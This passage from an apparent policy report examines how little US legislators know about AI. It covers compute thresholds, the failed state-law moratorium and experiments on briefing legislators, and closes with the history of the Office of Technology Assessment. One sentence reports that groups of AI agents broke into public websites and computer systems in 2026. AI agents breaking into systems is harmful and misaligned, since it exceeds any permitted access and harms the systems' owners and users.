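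The executive order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. None of the later laws in the table includes it, though the two state laws that are in force or soon will be are partly meant to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons. The drafters may have left it out on purpose because they were writing about general-purpose models. But a legislator who copied the main threshold without the reasoning behind it wouldn't have known there was a choice to make.

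Over time, a fixed threshold misses some capable models and covers too many ordinary ones. Companies can now train a good model with much less computation than they once needed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model behind its R1 system, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. That amount is below every threshold in the table. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models use more and more computation, so a threshold that once covered one or two companies comes to cover many. The revenue condition in California and New York protects small companies from being covered this way, but it doesn't help the laws reach capable models trained with less computation.

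Specialists knew that compute is only a proxy for risk when they proposed thresholds based on it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds in 2024 as a first filter, mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued the same year that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to be a basis for regulation. Ignorance makes the proxy hard to replace, even though specialists chose it knowingly. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold itself. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them, which requires members to care about a definition that their constituents probably never mention.

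### Harms that people can picture

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes websites remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The House had passed it by 409 to 2. Three days after the signing, the House voted to stop states regulating AI. Almost every state now has some law on deepfakes, but only three have a frontier AI law. Most of the AI laws that states had enacted by mid-2025 covered health care, government use, crime, employment, elections or the courts, according to PolitiFact.

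People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It is easier to picture classmates sharing a fake nude photograph of a teenager than a model giving a novice the missing step in making a pathogen, which takes more explaining and has never been caught on film. The same tendency showed in the midterms. Data centres are about the only part of the AI industry that voters can see in person, and Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

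Rational ignorance probably leads to too little legislation on rare, large harms. But a perfectly informed legislator might also start with deepfakes, because the harm is happening now, the law is short, and police and courts already know how to handle such cases. Knowing more biology might only change how soon that legislator moved on to frontier models.

State AI committees, whose job was to study the subject, provide better evidence of a knowledge gap. By 2025, 31 states had set up such committees and 18 of them had published reports. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded all 18 reports and found that they gave more weight to benefits than to risks and treated the risks briefly and vaguely. They compared the reports with a catalogue of risks from academic research, and academics in that field look for harms, so part of the gap is a difference in outlook.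 Outlook is a weaker explanation for the vagueness, because a committee that believes AI is mostly good can still describe precisely what could go wrong.

Concern about vivid harms can also protect laws about less vivid ones. Blackburn opposed the moratorium largely because it threatened state laws on children's safety online. The moratorium's defeat left California free to pass SB 53, which addresses risks that hardly anyone had raised in the debate.

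### Waiting for an alarm

In September 2026 several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Groups of AI agents had recently broken into public websites and computer systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the week that followed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. Lieu promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" and privately proposed a select committee on AI. Obernolte and Trahan campaigned for the FRONTIER Act.

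Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier, and the case for it was much the same as before. The news got their colleagues to listen when a year of briefings hadn't, because it reached every member at once, took no effort to absorb, and made voters likely to ask what members were doing about it.

Then Speaker Johnson said the House would do nothing on AI before its recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By early December Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. Solender points out that bipartisan laws usually follow crises, and lists the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. But both parties had wanted an infrastructure law for years, so the pattern is weaker than the list suggests. Alarm gives members a reason to act, but it isn't enough when their leaders don't want to.

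If legislators wait for a crisis before acting, the law is too weak beforehand and may be too strict or badly aimed afterward, because a frightened legislature has even less time to read. In the case of derivatives, twelve years passed between Born's warning in 1998 and the reform law of 2010. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever crisis turns up. The quality of those proposals is therefore important, and the best time to check them is before a crisis.

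### Was it really ignorance?

Each of these outcomes can be explained without ignorance. Companies wanted the moratorium, and donors rewarded its supporters. Republicans dislike regulation. Informed people disagree about what will happen. One way to choose between these explanations and ignorance is to look at what people did once they were informed.

Greene is the best example of ignorance shaping a legislator's position. She changed sides after learning one fact, even though this meant opposing her party and some embarrassment. She already held the views she gave as her reasons, so learning the fact must have made the difference.

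The sponsors of the AI provision in Trump's tax bill are the best evidence against ignorance as an explanation, because they knew what the provision contained. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Republicans tried again within five months of its public defeat in the Senate, and more information wouldn't have changed their minds. Knowledge of AI didn't bring members together either. Obernolte and Lieu both have relevant degrees, but Obernolte said a large collection of state laws was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", while Lieu voted against the bill. In September 2026, Johnson and Trump had also heard the warnings and were unmoved.

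In the other cases, the votes alone don't show which explanation is right. A member might vote for Citigroup's text out of ignorance, out of gratitude for donations or because the old rule was clumsy. The same problem applies to deepfake laws and borrowed thresholds. Experiments that give facts to some legislators and not to others can better separate these explanations, but nobody ran one on these votes.

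On this evidence, interests and ideology mostly decide which side leading members take. Ignorance matters more among the hundreds of other members, and more for individual clauses than for whole bills. Interests and ignorance also work together, because a company gains from a buried clause only if most members don't read it. Briefing the sponsors of such a clause is a waste of time, but briefing members like Greene before the vote might have been enough to stop it.

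The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislators who try to "future proof" the law against AI lack knowledge that nobody could give them. Since the printing press, he says, people have greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation. The information needed for a good detailed rule is scattered among thousands of people and keeps changing, so legislators have to guess. The best-organised companies help them guess and shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies then find the rules too laborious to update. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state while larger rivals could afford to comply. He would rely mainly on general law, such as the law of fraud, contract, crime and liability for harm, which courts can adapt case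 by case.

Dickinson's argument is strong against the compute threshold, a guess made in 2023 that four laws now contain in one form or another. It is weaker against disclosure rules. Legislators can require companies to report safety incidents without predicting anything, and the reports provide some of the knowledge that Dickinson says legislators lack. General law also works mostly after the damage is done. A court can order a company to pay for a harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter companies enough. Someone also has to prove what the model did, which is difficult if the developer had no duty to keep records.

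The knowledge problem doesn't support a ban on state laws either. The moratorium left general law in place, as Dickinson would want, but it rested on a forecast that no state would need a special rule for AI before 2035. At Greene's hearing, the expert witnesses mostly agreed that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation, but they also said they couldn't predict what rules AI would need in ten years.

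## Briefings by people

Marjorie Taylor Greene changed her position on the AI moratorium after learning one fact, but finding out how often that happens requires briefing randomly chosen legislators and comparing them with the rest. A few researchers have done this, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their results suggest that a short briefing in person from someone inside the legislature changes about 5 decisions in every 100, and that an email may get attention but seldom does more than that.

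### Zelizer's veterans' bills

For his dissertation, Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus, an informal, bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, in the lower house of a Southern state. House members were short of information about veterans. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on them. After the committee was abolished, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no such fall for other bills.

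Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 pending bills and drew four at random for each of 76 legislators. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he went through the reports with them face to face. He told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a state scholarship. The report on it covered the current rules, the problem, the fix, the sponsors and the cost, which was over $200,000 a year.

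He then counted cosponsorships, in which a legislator publicly signs on to a colleague's bill. He paired each legislator with each bill, which gave 304 briefed pairs and 912 unbriefed ones. Legislators signed on in 13.5% of the briefed pairs and 8.1% of the unbriefed ones. After adjusting for popular bills and for legislators who sign a lot, he estimated the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The claim that briefings raise support by 60% comes from this result, which amounts to about 16 extra signatures.

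The briefings did more than make legislators aware that a bill existed. Every legislator hears about a bill that reaches the floor, yet the effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for bills that died earlier (5.2 points).

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Legislators who had signed few of a sponsor's other bills were hardly more likely to sign after a briefing, while those with an average record of signing them were about twice as likely (10.7% with a briefing, 5.1% without). When Zelizer measured that record from the previous session only, the pattern could have been due to chance. If it is real, a briefing mostly helps people act on their existing leanings, and briefing a whole chamber on an AI bill might sharpen its disagreements.

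One bill had a serious drafting error that led powerful lobbyists to oppose it, and Zelizer's briefing on the bill was critical. Among legislators he had not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards, and the difference in cosponsorship could well be due to chance. But the result is the best sign in any of these studies that legislators were using the information, since briefings that worked only as sales pitches would have raised support for a bad bill too.

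The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, but nobody had told the briefed legislators. They held back from the repaired bill because of information that had once been true but was out of date.

### What office mates pass on

Most legislators in that house shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, so Zelizer could test whether a briefing also influenced the office mates of those who received it. He repeated the experiment the following year, and the journal article *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* pools the results. A briefing raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points, and having a briefed office mate raised it by 3.5 points.

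The second-hand effect appeared only on bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points on bills that failed in committee. This fits the older interview studies, in which members described asking a colleague for guidance during the roll call. Legislators seem to look for a cue only when they have to vote.

The result is less solid than it looks in the pooled figures. Zelizer found no office-mate effect in the first year, and the whole effect comes from the second. He also estimates that a briefing and a briefed office mate together add 11.8 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. But the raw rates were almost identical whether a legislator had both (19.7%), only the briefing (20.8%) or only the briefed office mate (19.1%), so that finding depends on the statistical adjustment.

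Office mates are also friends who chose each other, and no suite in the study mixed the parties. Cues from an AI briefing that pass between office mates therefore reach people who already think alike.

To test whether information could cross party lines, Zelizer ran a separate experiment with a bipartisan caucus of first-term members. Each member offered several bills, and the staff randomly chose one for that member to present at a meeting. Nine members presented, which left 16 of their other bills for comparison. Cosponsorship rose by 28 points among members of the other party who attended and by about 3 points among members who stayed away. The 28-point estimate rests on 47 pairs and has a standard error of 17 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Under the informational theory of committees, like-minded colleagues should believe each other more readily. Zelizer suggests instead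 that members have more to learn from discussing the other party's bills because they know so little about them, though the evidence for this is still weak.

### Does it matter who does the briefing?

In the second year of Zelizer's study, an outside advocate gave legislators the same information as the caucus staffer did (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who went to caucus meetings and hosted a public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

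| Who gave the briefing | Legislator-bill pairs | Share cosponsored | Effect after adjustment | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1,084 | 16.3% | | |
| Advocate | 96 | 13.5% | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Staffer | 116 | 26.7% | +4.0 points | 3.1 |

The staffer's raw gain of more than 10 points was mostly luck, so it overstates how persuasive the staffer was. Two of the 16 bills were popular with everyone, and the random draw gave the staffer more than a fair share of them.

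Suppose, as an invented example, that legislators sign the two popular bills 70% of the time and the other 14 about 9% of the time, for an average of roughly 16%. A fair draw would put 14 or 15 of the staffer's 116 pairs on the popular bills. If 27 landed there instead, the staffer's rate would be about 23% even if the briefings had no effect. Comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill removes this problem, and doing so left a difference of 4.0 points.

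With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the staffer had any effect. The case for an effect depends on combining the two years. Zelizer found an effect of about 5 points in the first year and about 4 in the second, and the pooled estimate of 4.5 has a standard error of only 1.9.

The gap between the staffer and the advocate is about 5 points after adjustment, with a standard error of about 3.7, so it could also be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. That is plausible and fits Lupia and McCubbins's account of when people believe a speaker, but Camp and colleagues' results don't establish it.

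The other three experiments in the paper took place in a Northeastern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, emailed about 200 legislators a research summary on student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. Between 0% and 3% tweeted, and those who got the research were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. With so few tweets in either group, the experiments could detect only a large effect. Briefing legislators two years in a row didn't lead to more tweets either.

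Camp and colleagues also cite a study by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff did change the legislator's public position, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. The information was presumably no better at dinner, so the social setting probably made the difference.

All of this evidence is about lobbying late in the process, when the text was nearly final. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, by supplying drafts and research to their allies.

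### Emails about AI

The only large experiment on informing legislators about AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. One group received a story, another received factual information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Within each group, the email emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

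The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to matter. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and this held in both parties (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

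These percentage increases are probably relative to a low base rate. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a similar trial on mental health policy, researchers emailed about 6,500 state legislators in 2021. About 19% opened the first email, 3% clicked a link and 0.3%, or roughly 20 people, asked for a consultation. If 3% of the control group in the AI study also engaged, a 34% increase would mean about one more office in every hundred.

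A legislator who clicks on the Robert Williams story has shown interest in AI but hasn't necessarily learned much about AI policy, and may come away thinking it is mostly about policing. Stories are a good way to get a meeting, but someone still has to explain the bill.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which need the emails least, responded to them most. But offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also responded more, so there was some unmet demand.

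A more persistent email campaign changed what legislators posted on social media. In a trial by Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, academics sent up to 75 short research summaries over a year to about 3,000 state legislators on health committees, while another 1,000 got none. The legislators who received the summaries published 24% more posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. They mentioned things like statistical methods 67% more often, but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. They could have picked up phrases from the emails, so the posts don't show that they understood the studies. The more useful result may be that each summary sent to the group led to about two exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, or roughly one exchange for every 20 legislators over the year.

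### Help on request, and people who can act alone

Researchers are more effective when they first ask an office what it needs. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*) ran a trial on child and family policy with 96 congressional offices. Project staff asked each office in one group about its plans, then matched it with researchers who could answer its questions, write fact sheets or comment on draft bills. The other offices got publicly available research but no meetings with researchers.

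Over the next six months, 23% more of the assisted offices than of the others introduced a bill that used research language, though the assisted offices were no more likely to introduce any child and family bill. Crowley and colleagues also surveyed staff, and those in the assisted offices put 7% more value on research for understanding issues. They did not put more value on using research to write specific policies, which a bill about AI would require.

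Research language is a loose measure, because a bill counted whether it cited a finding or merely called for a study. Legislators already find it easy to call for a study of AI.

The largest effect on actual policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited 881 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. A comparison group of 937 other mayors got no invitation. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the comparison group were sending the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who did not come, the increase was just under 4 points.

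The mayors also wanted the information. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could spend lottery tickets on learning the results of studies of early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. They would pay more for larger studies, and about three quarters changed their estimates after seeing the results. Hjort and colleagues ask why officials who value research hadn't already found it. Friedman would probably say they didn't know it existed, and this is one of the few cases where the evidence fits inadvertent ignorance better than rational ignorance.

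A mayor who learns about reminder letters can order them herself, while a legislator needs dozens of colleagues to agree. The letters are also cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and several randomised trials show that they work. No frontier AI law has comparable evidence, so a presenter can tell a legislator what an AI bill says and what experts dispute, but can't show that it will prevent an accident.

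Veterans' bills were also an easy subject, because hardly anyone opposes helping veterans, though lobbyists objected to the misdrafted bill and business groups to one on paid time off. On AI, legislators hear from hundreds of lobbyists and from their party leaders. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois because early AI policy looked bipartisan and might not stay so. Five points is therefore probably closer to the maximum effect of one briefing on positions on a contested AI bill than to the average effect.

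### Signatures and understanding

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has run one of the largest briefing programmes on the subject. It meets UK parliamentarians and asks them to back its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By its own count, it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 supporters by May 2026.

ControlAI's figure of roughly three supporters for every four meetings isn't directly comparable with Zelizer's 5 points, which is the difference between people who had a briefing and people who did not. ControlAI's figure is a total with no comparison group. Parliamentarians who agree to meet a campaign group are more likely than most to sympathise with it, and some would have signed even if they had only received the statement by post. Signing is also a small commitment, because a general call for binding rules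 doesn't tie anyone to a particular threshold, penalty or regulator.

The campaign has still given anyone drafting a bill a list of 125 people to approach, and has shown the government that the issue has support. If the supporters are all MPs and peers, they make up a little under a tenth of the two houses. Signatures alone are unlikely to produce a law, since the government controls the drafting.

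The list can't show whether the signatories understand the issue any better, and most of the experiments have the same limitation. They tracked what legislators did, through cosponsorships, clicks and social media posts. Only the Brazilian study checked whether people's beliefs about the policy had changed.

An adviser should decide whether a briefing is meant to win support or improve understanding. A briefer who wants support will choose the most alarming true facts and leave out the best objections, while one who wants understanding has to accept that some people will end up opposed. A briefer can do both honestly, as long as they say openly which side they are on. One way to tell the two kinds of briefing apart afterwards is to ask whether the briefing could have lowered support for a badly drafted bill, as Zelizer's seems to have done.

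### How to brief a legislator on an AI bill

The best person to brief legislators is probably someone who works for the legislature and answers to both parties, such as a caucus or committee staffer. Permanent nonpartisan staff would do well where they exist. An outside group can gain some of the same trust by sending a university researcher, since, according to Scott and colleagues, policymakers trust university research more than work from think tanks and advocacy groups. It can also bring someone who disagrees with it.

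One page is enough for one bill, with 10 or 15 minutes to talk it through. Zelizer covered four bills in a single meeting this way. For a frontier AI bill, the page should give:

- what the law requires of AI companies now
- what the bill would make them do, by when, and what happens if they don't
- who decides the technical questions, such as which abilities count as dangerous
- what it would cost, and whom
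- the best argument against the bill
- who wrote the page and who pays them

Zelizer's briefing pages did not include the opposing case, an omission that matters more on a disputed subject like AI. An opponent of the bill should write a line giving that case, or at least approve it, much as AIPI and a critic agreed on the questions for its SB 1047 poll. Members will hear the objection anyway, and will trust the briefer less if it comes as a surprise.

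Committee members need a briefing while they can still change the bill's text. Other legislators will mostly pay attention when a vote is near, so a second round should come a few days before the floor debate. If there isn't time to brief everyone, it makes sense to start with one person in each shared office and with the members whose lead others already follow on the subject.

At the end of the meeting, the briefer should have the legislator explain the bill back and correct any misreading. Someone then has to track amendments and send a two-line note whenever one makes the page inaccurate. Zelizer's flawed bill is the reason for this step, and AI bills change a great deal as they move through the legislature.

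### How to test a briefing

A test starts with a list of legislators and a list of bills. The tester draws at random which bills each legislator will hear about, while giving every bill the same share of briefings, which would have prevented the bad luck in the staffer's draw. Before the test, the tester should get approval from party leaders, the caucus and the bills' sponsors, as Zelizer did, and write down what will count as success.

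Changes in position are hard to detect because they are small. For two groups of equal size, the number of legislator-bill pairs needed in each is about:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of support without a briefing and p₂ is the rate with one. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 16% to 21%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.166) ÷ 0.0025, or about 950 pairs in each group, compared with 116 in the staffer's group.

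If each legislator is briefed on four bills, 950 briefed legislator-bill pairs would require 238 legislators, more than twice the membership of the 99-seat house in Zelizer's study. Leaving each legislator unbriefed on 12 other bills provides three comparison pairs for every briefed one, which cuts the requirement to about 660 briefed pairs, or 165 legislators. The test would still have to run in several states.

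These figures treat every pair as independent, but they aren't, because some people sign everything. That habit mostly cancels out when the tester briefs each legislator on some bills and not others, since each person is then compared with themselves. If the tester instead briefs some legislators on every bill and others on none, the test needs more pairs. For example, if a legislator's decisions on four bills have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement goes up by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1, to about 1,240 pairs, or 310 legislators, in each group. A legislator who hears about the briefing from an office mate also no longer belongs in the comparison group, so the tester should assign whole offices at random.

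Understanding is much easier to test because a good briefing should change it a lot. If 30% of legislators can say who sets the danger thresholds under a bill before a briefing and 60% can afterwards, the same formula calls for about 40 people in each group. Nobody has to go without a briefing, because the briefer can ask half of the legislators, chosen at random, at the start of their meetings and the other half at the end. That takes 80 meetings, half as many as ControlAI has held, and the same test would work equally well for a machine-written page.

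## Technical staff inside the legislature

Outside experts who brief a legislator need another meeting each time an amendment changes the bill. Technical staff inside the legislature can follow every draft, including those that lobbyists circulate. *I Want My OTA* (Kate Kohn, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a draft that AI companies' lobbyists were taking to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

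California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to describe the disasters that a company has to plan for. The lobbyists' draft uses them to limit when the government may step in, and the word "imminent" limits intervention further. An aide who had worked on SB 53 would quickly notice the difference, but a busy member might see the familiar numbers and miss it.

### Four places to put an expert

A legislature can employ technical experts in members' offices, on committee staffs, or in a shared research service, or it can host fellows paid by an outside body.

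| | Whom they serve | Who pays | How fast | How it usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member's aide | One member | The member's fixed budget | Same day | Covers too many subjects, then leaves |
| Committee staff | One party's members on a committee | The committee's budget | Hours or days | Lose their jobs when the majority changes |
| Shared research service | Every member, or every committee | The legislature as a whole | Days for a summary, months for a new study | Arrives late, and few members would fight for it |
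| Loaned fellow | The office that takes them | A foundation, company or scientific society | Same day, after some months of learning | Leaves after a year or so, and may share the funder's outlook |

A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, according to a 2023 study by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Many of them answer constituents or deal with the press, and the few who work on legislation each cover several subjects. Since 2022 the House has required offices to pay staff at least $45,000 a year, and it caps senior aides' pay at a little over $200,000. AI companies can pay a good engineer several times that. The pay gap matters less than people tend to think, because an aide mostly needs to read the bill closely and see who decides what, and engineers have no special skill at that.

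Committee staff write much of the text, so they can fix a bad clause before a vote. The Brennan Center found that committees have lost more than 1,000 positions in three decades, and that the House science committee lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016. Each party has its own committee staff, and by custom the majority controls about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget. When Democrats take over in January, some of the Republican aides who worked on this year's AI bills will probably be looking for other jobs.

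The main shared services are the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and summarises existing research, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. According to a fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation, in 2019 the research service had a budget of $125 million and 543 employees, and the GAO had $589 million and 3,250 employees. Congressional staff of both parties trust these agencies. In one study that the Brennan Center cites, even the most ideological staffers trusted them twice as much as outside sources on their own side. But the research service works mostly from published material, and much of what is known about frontier models is inside the companies that develop them.

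Members need their own aides to tell them what is in a bill shortly before a vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she voted for the 2025 budget bill without knowing that pages 278 and 279 would restrict state AI laws for ten years, and probably no one but her own staff would have told her. Shared experts are better suited to questions such as whether a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Without them, each of the 535 offices would have to find the answer separately, and most wouldn't.

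### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, which provided neutral studies of what a technology could do and what the policy options were. In the 1960s, committees deciding on large science budgets got most of their advice from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created the office by law in 1972, and it started work in 1974. In its last full year it had a budget of about $22 million and around 200 people, of whom no more than 143 could be permanent staff.

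A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office. The board's chair alternated between the two chambers. A study usually went like this:

1. A committee chair asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board or the director could also start one.
2. The board decided which requests to accept, because there were far more than the staff could handle.
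3. Staff set up a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, and hired contractors to write technical papers.
4. Staff turned the papers into a report that people who write laws could use, and outside experts reviewed it.
5. The office published the report with a set of options and the likely consequences of each.

The office made no recommendations after its first assessment. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that it dropped them to stay out of arguments about values. He says staff took over the writing because congressional aides couldn't follow the early reports, which contractors had drafted. Even then, few members read the full reports, so the office produced one-page "Senator-sized summaries", and some members' offices still asked for larger type.

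Assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment took 18 months on average, according to Graves and Schuman (2020) in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. The usual total of about 750 reports includes background papers, case studies and workshop records. Staff remained available after finishing a big study. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees asked them to model how specific provisions would affect individual states. An 18-month report comes too late for most bills, but staff who have just finished one can answer a question about an amendment in an afternoon.

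Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on the board, said that one study of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers had saved $368 million. He was not a neutral judge, and nobody can know what Congress would have bought without the study, but savings of that size would have funded the office for more than 16 years at its final annual budget.

### What its critics said

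The most common complaint was that the office's reports came too late. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said they often appeared "well after the decisions had been made". Blair agrees that timing was one of the office's main problems and says he saw the same problem during his 20 years at the National Academies, which also advise the government.

The charge of bias is harder to assess. A 1984 paper for the office by Ash Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, concluded that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles was very unlikely to work as promised. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused after three outside reviewers supported Carter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls that year but accused its staff of wanting to discredit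 the shield. It also pointed out that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. A truthful answer to a technical question can help one party and make the office look partisan to the other.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was more open to the charge of partisanship in the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by Erica Goldman, describes how board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. The board then stopped choosing staff and expert panels, and a new director kept out of party fights. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called the office nonpartisan. A new AI office would probably also need about a decade to build that reputation.

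### Why it was easy to abolish

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut Congress's own staff first. The Office of Technology Assessment received less than 1% of the legislative budget, so Speaker Newt Gingrich could abolish a whole agency while giving up very little. A Heritage Foundation witness told Congress that the office did good and useful work but argued for closing it. Supporters tried to move most of the office to the Congressional Research Service for about $15 million a year. Senate appropriators said a merger would harm the service, and the Librarian of Congress, whose budget was at stake, opposed it. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*.

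Goldman thinks the Office of Technology Assessment closed because too few members ever used it, while Graves and Schuman report that it turned away many requests. Both can be right, because only committee chairs and the office's own leaders could ask for a study. Other members couldn't, so closing the office took away nothing they had asked for. Most of the chairs who had relied on it were Democrats who had just lost their posts. By Blair's account, about a third of the members were new that year and didn't know what the office was. In the terms used for voters, their ignorance was inadvertent, because they hadn't tried the office's advice and rejected it.

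Members of Congress have an incentive not to fund any such office. At the old budget, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's dollars, it would cost about $84,000 per member, roughly the price of one more aide each. A member can send her own aide to a meeting in her district, but she gets only a small share of the credit for a good shared office, and voters who think Congress is overstaffed would rather she cut it.

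### The successor and two offices abroad

Congress gradually moved technology assessment to the GAO, which published 16 assessments between 2002 and early 2020. In 2019 the GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The Brennan Center found that the team grew from 49 people that year to 157 by August 2023, more than the permanent staff of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The two offices' staff numbers aren't quite comparable, since some of the GAO team audit federal science programmes or write guides on estimating costs.

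The team works faster than the old office did and writes shorter reports. Besides full assessments, it writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents in September 2025. Blair complains that the GAO hasn't reproduced the old office's peer review and access to outside advisers. But the team told the Brennan Center that it calls expert panels for most assessments, and it consulted 280 experts between 2019 and 2022. The bigger difference is probably political, because the GAO team has no board like the old office's, which gave a dozen senior members of both parties a reason to defend its reports.

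The GAO's science and technology team belongs to a large agency that Congress can't abolish as a symbolic gesture, but it is vulnerable to cuts to the agency's budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting that budget by 49%. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany 2025) quotes the agency's head, Gene Dodaro, warning that he would lose 63% of his staff and have to curtail science and technology work. The danger has eased for now. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller 2026) reports that a November spending bill would raise the agency's funding by nearly 6%.

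Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract that the Bundestag renews every few years. Members from every party group help choose the subjects, so small opposition parties get some use out of it too. The office published a study of ChatGPT and similar models within six months of ChatGPT's launch, one of the first by any parliament, as Transformer notes. An American assessment used to take three times as long, though the German study was a background paper, not a full assessment. The staff could write it quickly because they were already in place when the committee asked.

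Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 on donations, and Parliament later took over its funding and made it permanent. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that outside experts check before any MP or peer sees it. The permanent staff is small, and doctoral students write many of the notes during three-month placements. Its general explainer on AI came out in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT, and a note on policy followed in January 2024. A POSTnote is short enough for an MP to read before a debate, and the office does not also serve a government department. But it has far too little money and staff to test AI models, so it depends on what others publish about them, including the government's own AI Security Institute.

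### The atomic energy committee

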